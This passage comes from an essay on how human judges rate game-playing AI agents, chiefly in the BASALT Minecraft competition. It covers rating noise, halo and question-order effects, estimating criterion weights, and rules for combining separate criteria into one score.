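Even the larger ratios could reflect chance or the choice of judges. TrueSkill treats every answer as independent evidence, but the seven judges filled in an average of 38 forms each. If some of them had unusual ideas about what counts as fast, a new group of judges could give quite different ratings. Each pair also had only about eleven comparisons per task. On the waterfall task, judges preferred the hybrid agent to the humans 70% of the time on "best", 90% on "fastest" and 60% on human-likeness. These percentages would fit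 just ten forms, in which case the difference between "best" and "fastest" in direct matches is only two answers. With 72 gaps to check (24 pairs and three questions), about three would have a ratio above 2 by chance even if all the players were equally good.

Three of the four players were also the team's own agents, so the results may not carry over to a more varied field.

The same judge also answered all three questions on one form, so any halo effect would make the three rankings look more alike than they would with separate judges. One way to reduce this effect is to ask only one question per viewing, as *MultiWorldBench* (2026) does for generated videos.

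### A separate contest for human-likeness

The organisers of the 2021 competition gave a separate prize for the most human-like agent. Shah and colleagues explain that they judged it in the same way as the main contest, except that people compared how human-like the agents were instead of how well they did the task. KAIROS won this prize as well.

This was a separate round, so the result can't come from judges copying one answer to the next on the same form. Judges may still think of competent play as human-like, whichever question they answer. The result also covers only first place, since Shah and colleagues don't give the rest of the human-likeness ranking. With ten teams, the winner of the main contest would have had a one in ten chance of also winning on human-likeness even if the two questions were unrelated.

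Even first place in the main contest was uncertain. The top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues think it plausible that another round of judging would have reordered them. So we can't learn much from the two contests about how far the rankings agree.

The public answers from 2022 would allow a much better test because they cover 17 agents and at least six specific questions per task. Milani and colleagues published TrueSkill ratings only for the overall question, and nobody seems to have published a ranking of all 17 agents on each specific question. Judging by their analysis of six players, such rankings would mostly agree on the best and worst players, with the human experts at or near the top on every question and the random agent near the bottom on almost everything except harm to the village. Milani and colleagues recommend treating a good score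 for the random agent on anything other than harm as a sign that the judges may not have been paying attention.

### Evidence from other games

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent in a shooting game where two teams of two fight to hold a zone. The first followed hand-written rules. The second was a single neural network that learned the whole game by trial and error. The third used a language model to switch between four separately trained skills, such as fighting and retreating. Fifteen people played against each kind of agent and rated it from 1 to 5 on challenge, skill, coordination, enjoyment and human-likeness.

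The language-model agent got the highest average rating on four of the five questions and tied with the single network on challenge. The rule-based agent came last on all five. So the choice of question made almost no difference to the players' ranking. But that ranking was very different from some of the rankings based on game results:

| Measure | Rules | Single network | Language model with skills |
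|---|---|---|---|
| Wins when rules played language model | 51.5% | – | 46.4% |
| Wins against human teams | 13.3% | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| Kills per death against other agents | 0.41 | 2.07 | 0.90 |
| Players who chose it as most human-like | 1 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The rule-based agent narrowly beat the language-model agent, though the difference was not statistically significant, and both easily beat the single network. Ranking by kills per death reverses this order. The single network was good at shooting opponents but bad at holding the zone, which is how a team wins.

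The strangest result is that the network tied for first on challenge even though it beat human teams in only one of 90 games. Perhaps it felt challenging because it shot so often. In games against other agents, its median was 87 shots, compared with 26 for the rule-based agent. Either way, players' ratings of challenge didn't depend only on how likely they were to lose. With only 15 players, we can't tell whether the five questions produced such similar rankings because one agent really was better in every respect or because of a halo effect.

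People's opinions of an agent also differ from its results when they play on the same team. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people played Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see their partner's cards but not their own. Each person played with two of eight agents and rated how well they and each agent worked together. The correlation between the team's score and this rating was only 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two agents that were especially good at playing with unfamiliar AI partners got low ratings from people.

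The participants also answered seven questions comparing their two partners, including which they preferred, which they trusted more and which was the better Hanabi player. Siu and colleagues added the seven answers together, so their published results don't include a separate ranking for each question or show whether people preferred the partner they considered the better player.

In other studies, the ranking hardly changes. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with three agents. The same agent helped them get the highest task score, was their most common first choice and had the highest ratings on every part of the survey.

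Two tests of the same quality can also agree. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), evaluators watched pairs of videos and picked the more human-like one. Actual humans won 74% of their comparisons, the best agent 71% and the worst 14%. The results were consistent with a separate Turing test, in which people tried to tell the same agents from humans. Changing the format of a question seems to affect the ranking less than changing the quality being judged.

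### When to expect a different order

If one agent is better than another on everything the judges care about, it should win whether they compare the two on a single criterion or overall, however each judge weights the criteria. This is why the human experts would probably have won the 2022 competition under almost any reasonable question.

Very good or very bad agents can therefore make rankings look more stable than they are. In the Hanabi study, agents' average scores with unfamiliar AI partners had a correlation of 0.37 with people's ratings. The correlation fell to 0.05 without one of the eight agents, which chose its moves at random and did badly on both measures. Similarly, the answers to two BASALT questions could both place experts above typical entries and typical entries above random actions, but rank the typical entries completely differently.

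Agents with similar scores will often swap ranks even if the question has no effect. Suppose one agent is truly 1 point better than another and the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, which is typical of the ratings from Goecks and colleagues. Two separate groups of judges answering the same question would rank the agents in opposite orders about 44% of the time. If the true difference were 5 points, they would do so about 2% of the time. To show that the question causes a reversal, researchers would need to ask at least one question twice and check that the order changes more between questions than between repeats.

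The question is most likely to matter when doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another. A player that spends two more minutes looking for a cliff will probably make a more beautiful waterfall but finish later. The criteria conflict less in FindCave, because a player that searches well will usually find a cave sooner.

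## What goes into an overall verdict?

Nobody asked the 2022 BASALT judges how much weight they gave to speed, looks or anything else in their overall verdicts. But they also answered the specific questions, so in principle we can estimate the weights from their answers.

### Estimating the weights

The usual method is logistic regression. For each comparison and each criterion $k$, let $d_k$ be +1 if the left player did better, −1 if the right player did better and 0 if neither did. A direct question fits the same scheme: if only the left player created a waterfall, the difference is +1. The model adds up the differences, each multiplied by a weight $w_k$, and turns the sum into a probability:

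$$S = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_n d_n, \qquad P(\text{left preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-S}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $e^S$ as the ratio of the two players' strengths. Researchers often add a constant to $S$ in case judges tend to favour one side of the screen.

Suppose, to invent an example, that judges give a weight of 2 to completing the task and 0.5 each to human-likeness and looks. If the left player loses on completion but wins on the other two, then $S = -2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = -1$, and judges prefer that player about 27% of the time. Here are some other cases:

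| Completion | Human-likeness | Looks | $S$ | Chance that judges prefer the left player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 27% |

If every criterion had a weight of 1, the chance in the last row would be 73% instead of 27%, so changing only the weights can change who wins.

Researchers fit the weights to the verdicts the same way they fit Bradley-Terry strengths to match results. If judges prefer the left player in 88% of the comparisons where only completion differs, the weight for completion must be about $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. The simplest way to handle draws is to leave them out, but that would lose a large share of the comparisons. A better way is to have the model predict a draw whenever $S$ is close to zero.

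Milani and colleagues suggest using their data to find out which factors most influence overall assessments, but they don't report such an analysis, and nobody else seems to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from judgments of text, speech and academic papers.

### Weights that people have estimated

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had people rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, six of the ten kinds had a weight above zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request lowered them much less, and Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall ratings under-represent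 these errors.

Those low weights may also be due to people failing to notice factual errors that they would care about. Annotators may have missed many factual errors too, and a regression underestimates the weight of anything measured badly. Agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. The four kinds of error with no weight each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, too rarely to reveal much about whether people minded them.

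For recordings of speech, *SpeechCritic* (2026) used a logistic model much like the one above, with five criteria. Adding up the five differences predicted the majority's overall choice 92.1% of the time, which matched a more flexible model that could weight them separately. Listeners may still weigh the five criteria unequally, because if the same recording tends to win on all of them, almost any weights will pick the same winner. The test also left out comparisons on which the raters had no overall majority, where weights would probably matter most.

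Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, and give it an overall rating. The contribution score was by far the best predictor of the overall rating, though the other two scores also helped predict it.

### What the weights can and can't show

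A regression can show which criteria predict the verdict when the other listed criteria stay the same, but only if the data include comparisons in which the criteria favour different options. If human-likeness and looks always favoured the same player in the invented example, the data would show only that their weights add up to 1, and weights of 1 and 0 would fit exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Real criteria are rarely this closely tied, but weaker correlations also make the weights less certain. In an ordinary linear regression, a criterion's weight is about 2.3 times as uncertain when the criterion has a correlation of 0.9 with the best combination of the others as when it is unrelated to them.

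Criteria missing from the list can also distort the weights of those on it. Suppose judges dislike damage to the mountainside, which isn't on the waterfall form, and the most efficient players cause most of it by digging straight through. The regression would then understate how much judges value efficiency. In the house task, a player that tries to build may knock down part of the village, while one that stands still does no harm. If harm were the only criterion in the regression, judges might appear to like it. Adding the question about which structure looked most like a house should remove much of this effect.

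The weights may also not match those of any individual judge. If half the judges care only about speed and half only about looks, the regression will give both moderate weight. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) sets out a way to check for this by estimating each rater's weights separately and counting the raters whose weights point in the opposite direction to the group's. The BASALT data allow even a rough estimate only for the few most active workers. The average worker made about 12 comparisons per task (47 over four tasks), which is too few to estimate weights for the six or more specific questions on each form.

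Finally, a weighted sum may be the wrong kind of rule. Kitch and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that no set of fixed weights can describe. They prove that when people use such rules and some combinations of scores are much more common than others in the data, a linear regression can get the relative importance of two criteria backwards. Their method assumes only that doing better on a criterion never lowers the overall score. On hotel reviews, it removed up to 69% of a linear model's avoidable error, but this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

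### The halo effect

The overall verdict can also influence the answers to the specific questions. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying how officers were rated in the US Army. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the cadets, general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with flying ability, a very specialised skill.

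These correlations seem too high, but they don't prove that one judgment influenced another. Perhaps intelligent cadets really were fitter. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, make this objection to correlational studies in general and describe an experiment that avoids it. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was warm and trusted his students, and in the other he was cold and thought they would cheat on the reading without weekly tests. Each of 118 students watched one interview, said how much they would like him as a teacher and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

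Students who saw the warm version rated their liking for him at 5.48 on average on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 among those who saw the cold version. Most of the first group found his appearance appealing, while most of the second found it irritating. The ratings of his mannerisms differed in the same way. About half the first group liked his accent, while the great majority of the second found it irritating. To check that he hadn't just smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. Silent films can't rule out a change in his accent, so the evidence about accent is weaker.

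The students had all the information they needed to judge the instructor's looks. A BASALT judge often has less information, for example when deciding whether a player noticed a cave, so a general impression could influence the verdict even more.

Hosking and colleagues found something similar in judgments of AI text. In some pairs of texts, they replaced one with the same model's answer to a different request. Annotators were right to mark these texts down for relevance, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong or self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. In another experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either confidently or cautiously, and checked a sample of the texts themselves. They found factual errors in 24.6% of the confident texts, while the paid annotators found them in 2.2%. For the cautious texts, the figures were 12.5% and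 7.1%. A confident tone evidently made the annotators trust the content more.

Estimates of how much halo an ordinary set of ratings contains depend heavily on the method. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports ratings of ten products on nine criteria that rose and fell almost together, with a consistency coefficient of 0.98 out of 1. It attributes this to a halo from the product demonstrations and estimates that the nine criteria measured about one and a half qualities. But it has no independent measure of the products, and some may be better than others on every criterion.

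In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), trained human raters' scores for different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 across two sets of student essays. After a statistical model accounted for differences in the essays' quality, the correlations between the residuals were only 0 to 0.26. A model fitted to human and AI raters together gave residual correlations of 0.36 to 0.59 for the same human scores. So a high correlation between two BASALT questions would not by itself be evidence of a halo effect.

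### Testing for it with separate judges

A better test is to have different people answer different questions. Suppose judge $j$ scores a player's efficiency as $x_j = X + e_j$ and its picture as $y_j = Y + f_j$. Here $X$ and $Y$ are the average scores that a large group of judges would give, and $e_j$ and $f_j$ are this judge's departures from them. If $j$ and $k$ are two judges working independently, then

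$$\text{Cov}(x_j, y_j) = \text{Cov}(X, Y) + \text{Cov}(e_j, f_j), \qquad \text{Cov}(x_j, y_k) = \text{Cov}(X, Y).$$

A halo effect raises the correlation between the two scores when the same judge gives both. If the correlation between efficiency and picture scores were 0.6 when one judge gave both and 0.3 when different judges gave them, about half of the 0.6 would come from using the same judge.

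*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that crowd workers' scores varied less when they rated several criteria together. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* recommends scoring criteria in separate sessions or with separate panels of specialists.

However, separate judges remove only the part of the halo that differs from person to person. Someone who answers only the question about efficiency still sees the waterfall. If a tall waterfall makes everyone think the player moved well, this effect is part of $X$ and remains with separate judges. To remove it, the organisers could show one group only the walk up the mountain and another only the final picture. They could also copy Nisbett and Wilson's design by pairing the same walk with two different waterfalls and checking whether the ratings of the walk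 change.

### Does it matter which question comes first?

BASALT judges answered the specific questions before the overall one. Survey researchers have long studied this order, for example by asking people about their marriage and then about their life as a whole. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, ran three experiments to find out when answering a specific question first brings the general answer closer to the specific one and when it moves the two further apart. *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (1991) uses the rules of conversation to explain the difference. If the two questions seem unrelated, the specific one brings a topic to mind, and people use it in their general answer. If the questions seem to belong together, people avoid repeating themselves and take the general question to mean "apart from that,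 how is your life?"

A BASALT judge could react either way. The questions were on one page, so some judges may have taken the overall question to be about whatever the specific questions left out. But the instructions presented the specific questions as an aid to deciding who did better, which encourages judges to include them in the overall verdict. The effect could also be small. According to the psychology blog Replication Index, which cites a 2005 meta-analysis, earlier questions have only a slight and inconsistent influence on reported life satisfaction.

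Hosking and colleagues provide the closest test with AI outputs. One group checked texts against a list of errors and then rated them overall, while another group gave overall ratings without seeing the list. For almost every kind of error, the first group's overall ratings correlated more closely with the errors. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list had primed that group.

But the people who saw the list also marked the errors, so anyone who mistakenly thought a text was false would both mark an error and lower the rating. This would raise the correlation even if the list had no influence. A cleaner test would compare both sets of ratings with errors marked by a third group.

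The average ratings are more helpful, because they show whether the list changed the ranking:

| Source of the texts | Overall rating without the list | Overall rating after checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Falcon loses first place, the reference texts fall from third to last and Command 6B rises from last to third. All the averages are within 0.3 points of each other, so chance could easily explain these changes. In a second experiment with five models, both groups ranked the models in the same order, apart from a tie in one group. These results are not good evidence that a list of criteria changes which system wins, though it might when systems are close.

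Singer and LeMahieu, in *The Effect of Scoring Order* (2011), advise essay markers who have to give both kinds of score to give the holistic one first. This keeps the list of specific criteria from influencing the overall verdict, but it could make the halo effect worse, since markers who have just committed to a verdict may adjust the specific scores to match. Nisbett and Wilson's students also gave their overall opinion first. Having separate groups answer the two kinds of question avoids both problems, if the organiser can afford it. A cheaper option is to put the overall question first on a random half of the forms, which would at least measure how much the order matters.

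### What judges write about their verdicts

The BASALT judges also explained each verdict in writing, using about 37 words on average. These explanations can reveal considerations that a regression on the listed criteria would miss. In Milani and colleagues' waterfall example, neither player had finished the task, and the judge chose the one on the right because "at least they seemed to know how to navigate". This suggests that when both players fail, the judge compares how well they move. In the pen example, the judge complains that the losing player did nothing and "still behaved like a bot", so human-likeness seems to have mattered, at least in how the judge justified the choice.

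Counting such remarks would not show how much weight each criterion carries, however. Judges wrote slightly less about the pen (36 words) than about the cave or the waterfall (39). Milani and colleagues suggest that the pen's longer list of questions had already covered many of the judges' reasons. If so, judges leave out points they have just answered questions about, and their justifications understate the importance of the listed criteria. But a judge who is short of ideas may also borrow a reason from the list, which would overstate its importance.

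A more basic problem is that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, according to evidence reviewed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Sometimes they don't know that something has influenced them at all. For example, experimenters asked 34 of the students who watched the Belgian instructor whether liking him had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and most said it had not. Another 56 answered the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when the influence actually ran the other way. One student insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance".

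A BASALT judge may sincerely write that the left player moved more efficiently but have chosen that player because of its waterfall. Written reasons are a good source of criteria to consider for the next rubric. To find out whether a reason affects verdicts, researchers have to vary the feature it cites and see if the verdicts change.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Suppose a judge cares about location only if there is a waterfall. The left player picks the better location in two comparisons. Both players make waterfalls in the first, and neither does in the second. The judge prefers the left player in the first comparison and calls the second a draw. But in both comparisons the difference is 0 on "created a waterfall" and +1 on location, so the regression must predict the same verdict for both.

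The BASALT form avoids this case by having judges answer "draw" on location if neither player made a waterfall. A researcher could also fit separate weights for pairs in which both players succeeded. But such fixes require someone to anticipate each condition, which a holistic verdict does not.

There is fairly direct evidence that lists of criteria miss things people care about. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on jokes, decisions on academic papers and prizes for stories. For each of 42 tasks, they trained one model to predict the judgments from scores on a long list of criteria, which AI systems had proposed and applied, and a second model to predict them from both the scores and the texts. The second model predicted better in every field. The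 criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in peer review, creative writing and humour. They also estimated how much the criteria they had failed to find would add, and removed influences such as the time of posting. They do not claim that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge.

Judges can also recognise quality that a rubric misses. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators who compared outputs of deliberately different quality preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. Their preferences recovered the intended differences more reliably than expert-written rubrics did. When outputs were compared on individual rubric criteria, the better and worse ones got the same score about three quarters of the time. But people tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the advantage of direct comparison may come from length. Direct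 comparison was also faster, typically taking under two minutes versus nearly five for a rubric.

The freedom of a holistic verdict also lets irrelevant qualities affect it. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, overall ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed. That freedom also lets each judge use different weights. Kitch and Shah estimated the rating each ICLR review would have received if the reviewer had combined the three scores as reviewers typically do. In a simplified model of the conference, using these ratings would change nearly 16% of decisions.

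Kitch and Shah treat the difference between the two ratings as a bias, but some of it may come from reviewers who noticed a real strength or flaw that the three scores don't cover. One way to tell is to compare several reviews of the same paper. If only one reviewer rates it lower than the scores imply, that reviewer may weight the criteria unusually or have made a mistake, but if independent reviewers all do, something about the paper probably isn't covered by the criteria. BASALT's organisers could run the same check by showing the same pair of recordings to several judges, although it couldn't distinguish a real merit from something irrelevant that the judges all like, such as confident movement.

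## How do separate answers become one score?

BASALT's organisers never combined the specific answers into a score. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) handles grant applications similarly. Reviewers score each application on several criteria and then give an overall impact score. NIAID, the NIH's infectious-disease institute, tells applicants that the overall score is neither the sum nor the mean of the others. The criterion scores still predict it fairly well. *More on Criterion Scores* (2010) analysed 360 applications to NIGMS, another NIH institute, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the score for the applicants' approach and the overall score.

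Turning separate answers into one score requires a rule, and that rule determines which weaknesses an agent can make up for by doing well on other criteria.

### Several rules, two winners

In an invented example, agent A completes 90% of its attempts at the waterfall task, and agent B completes 50%. Judges score every completed attempt from 0 to 1 on location, picture and efficiency. A averages 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and B averages 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Let $C$ be the completion rate and $L$, $P$ and $E$ the three average scores. Their mean, $Q$, is 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B.

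| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | $(C + L + P + E)/4$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chosen weights, half on completion | $0.5\,C + 0.5\,Q$ | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Weights fitted to verdicts | $w_1 C + w_2 L + w_3 P + w_4 E$ | depends on the judges | depends on the judges |
| Gate at 60% completion | $Q$ if $C \geq 0.6$, otherwise 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Completion times mean quality | $C \times Q$ | 0.33 | 0.32 |
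| Product of all four | $C \times L \times P \times E$ | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| No total | $(C, L, P, E)$ | – | – |

With equal weights, a gain on one criterion offsets an equal loss on any other. For example, ten more percentage points of completion make up for a location score that is 0.1 lower. B wins because it is ahead on three of the four criteria.

Choosing weights changes how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another. If completion gets a weight of $w$ and the other three criteria share the rest equally, A wins whenever $w$ is above 0.4. So the organisers have to decide whether completion deserves more than 40% of the score, which is hard to judge by introspection. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare the importance of criteria two at a time. People could do the same. The method treats each answer as meaning that one weight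 is $\alpha$ times the other, and a standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios) finds weights that fit these ratios.

Suppose the organisers think completion matters more than each of the other three, which matter equally. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the agents tie at 0.58. With $\alpha = 3$, completion gets half the weight and A wins. The order of importance alone therefore does not determine the winner here.

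Fitted weights use the same formula, but the weights come from a regression on the judges' overall verdicts, as in the previous section. The exchange rates are therefore the ones that best predict those verdicts, whether or not the organisers would endorse them.

Under a gate, B's better pictures can't make up for a completion rate below the threshold, and A gains nothing from completing 90% rather than 60%. The result depends heavily on the exact threshold. If the organisers had set it at 50%, B would have qualified and won by 0.63 to 0.37.

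Multiplying the completion rate by the mean quality of completed attempts gives the average quality over all attempts, with failed attempts counted as zero. Applying a gate to each episode and then averaging therefore gives the same result. Under this rule, doubling the completion rate makes up for halving the quality. A scores slightly higher than B, but if each agent made 50 attempts, the chance error in B's completion rate alone would shift B's score by about 0.045, more than three times A's lead.

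Multiplying all four numbers puts B well ahead, because A is weak on both location and picture, and each low score lowers the whole product. Multiplication also requires scores with a true zero, which completion rates have and TrueSkill ratings don't.

The last option is to publish a separate rating for each criterion with no total, as Goecks and colleagues did with "best", "fastest" and "more human-like". A high rating on one criterion then can't offset a low rating on another, so one agent is better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Neither A nor B meets that standard, so a reader who needs to pick one still has to choose a rule for combining the ratings.

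### Winning on most criteria

It is tempting to avoid weights by counting: whichever agent wins on more criteria is better. But with three agents, this can go in a circle. Here are some more invented scores, where higher is better:

| Agent | Location | Picture | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on location and picture. Y beats Z on location and efficiency. Z beats X on picture and efficiency. Every comparison has a clear winner, but no agent is best overall. Adding up the scores gives each agent 6, and a rating system given all three results equally often would rate them about the same. If the organisers compared only X with Y and Y with Z, they would wrongly conclude that X beats Z.

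A single judge with two criteria can also have circular preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky considered three job applicants who score 2, 3 and 4 on intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 on experience. A manager who ignores one-point differences in intelligence and decides those cases on experience prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third. But the same manager prefers the third to the first, because they differ by two points in intelligence. A rubric that told judges to prefer the better picture, or the faster player if the pictures were about equally good, could have the same effect.

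Such circles needn't be mistakes. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) presented evidence that in many economic situations, a theory that gives each option a single value can't even approximately describe people's preferences. Nurmi argues in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* that violations of the theory often make intuitive sense.

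### Questions that depend on other questions

Some questions make sense only if the player got far enough in the task. BASALT handled these in at least three ways. For the questions about the waterfall's location and picture, Milani and colleagues told judges to answer "draw" if neither player had made a waterfall or taken a picture of one. For the animal pen, they told judges that an empty pen does not count as containing only one type of animal, so a player with an empty pen fails that question. Every comparative question on the waterfall and house forms also offered "N/A", with no instructions on when to use it. If neither player built a house, one judge might answer "draw" on the house's location and another "N/A".

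Whoever computes a score from these answers has to decide what they mean. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that agents F and G each appear in 20 waterfall comparisons. In eight of F's, neither player makes a waterfall. F wins on location in nine of the other twelve. G has only two comparisons without a waterfall and wins 11 of the other 18. Their scores on location are:

| Comparisons without a waterfall count as | F | G |
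|---|---|---|
| Ties, worth half a win each | 65% | 60% |
| Missing answers | 75% | 61% |
| Losses | 45% | 55% |

Ties pull both scores towards 50%, F's more than G's. Leaving out the comparisons with nothing to judge shows how often the agent wins the rest. Counting them as losses puts G ahead, because the location score then partly measures completion.

Even leaving them out doesn't fully separate location from completion. If only one player makes a waterfall, judges will presumably say that player chose the better location. To measure location alone, a researcher should use the answers to the direct question to keep only the comparisons in which both players made a waterfall. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, and their successes are independent, this discards 55% of their comparisons.

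A rating system has a similar problem when it treats a draw as evidence that two agents are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on about 160,000 human comparisons of two AI models' answers, 30% to 40% of which were draws. When the researchers didn't update ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later results slightly better, by 0.5% on average for TrueSkill and 3% for Elo, the chess rating system. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen comparisons didn't help. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest requests, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings.

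In those data, a draw often meant the request was too easy to separate the models. In BASALT, it probably more often meant the task was too hard for both players. If neither player makes a waterfall, a draw on the overall question is still useful evidence that they are similarly bad at the task, but a draw on location is not evidence that they are equally good at choosing a spot.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, uses a rubric of 129 criteria, 36 of which apply only to some tasks. When a criterion doesn't apply, its weight is divided among the remaining criteria in proportion to their own weights. In one example, this raises one criterion's weight from 2.94% to 3.21%. This is reasonable because the task determines which criteria apply. But in the waterfall task, whether judges can assess location depends on what the agent does. If they left out every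 question that a failed attempt made meaningless, an agent that moved efficiently but never placed any water could get a high score for efficiency alone.

### Counting one quality twice

On the animal-pen form, one failure can count several times. Five of the six direct questions are about the pen, so a player that builds no pen fails all five. A player that builds a perfect pen but catches no animals fails only the two about animals. With one point per question, including one for not harming the village, the first player would get 1 out of 6 and the second 4 out of 6. That difference may be fair, but it comes from how the organisers divided up the task, and they had no reason to design the questions as a points system.

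These questions are not redundant. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing a criterion and checking whether this changes what the rubric evaluates or only how it allocates points. By this test, the question about the gate should stay, because a pen can be enclosed without having a gate. The guide also warns against treating a prerequisite as a duplicate. For example, code has to compile before it can pass tests, but the two checks measure different things. Still, when the prerequisite fails, the agent loses points on both checks if the scores are simply added.

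The house form has a clearer overlap. It defines "appropriate" blocks as those found in the village's other houses, so a player that wins on blocks will often win on matching the village's style too. If the questions were weighted equally, matching the village would count about twice as much as choosing a good location.

In the example with agents A and B, repeating a question can change the winner. If the rubric had a second question about completion that always got the same answer as the first, the agents would tie at 0.58. With a third such question, A would win by 0.63 to 0.57. Completion would then make up half the score instead of a quarter, even though nobody had changed any weights.

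One way to prevent this is to give each category of criteria a fixed share of the total. In *MBABench-2.0*, adding questions to a category divides its share more finely without increasing it. Someone still has to set the shares and decide which category each question belongs to. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has language models write rubrics from the viewpoints of several roles, removes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria, partly because several roles proposing nearly the same thing may suggest that it is important. This makes more sense when the writers of the criteria are independent. If one organiser writes two similar questions about style, the repetition may only mean that style was easy to write questions about.

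### Can a simple sum beat an expert?

Despite these problems, a long line of evidence favors adding up criteria over having experts weigh them case by case. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed this evidence in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, comparing experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same kind of information. He called a sum "proper" if its weights came from fitting it to the outcome, and "improper" if they came from anywhere else, such as making them all equal.

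One of his examples concerns 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Faculty members later rated how well each student had done, on a scale from 1 to 5. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure covers only 23 of the students, because its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But Dawes found the same pattern in four other comparisons:

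| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
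| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The numbers are correlations with the true outcome. Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and in three of four cases they also beat weights fitted to the outcome. Few individual judges did better than equal weights. In the first study, only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists did.

The third column shows the results of replacing the judges with a formula fitted to their own predictions. The formula outperformed the judges in all five rows. One explanation is that it applies their policy without their lapses. The judges' particular weights can't have contributed much, because random weights with sensibly chosen signs did about as well on average. Most of the benefit seems to come from adding up the right variables consistently.

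Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining the information. In another study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a list of features and rated the overall severity. The doctors' overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

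### When the weights matter

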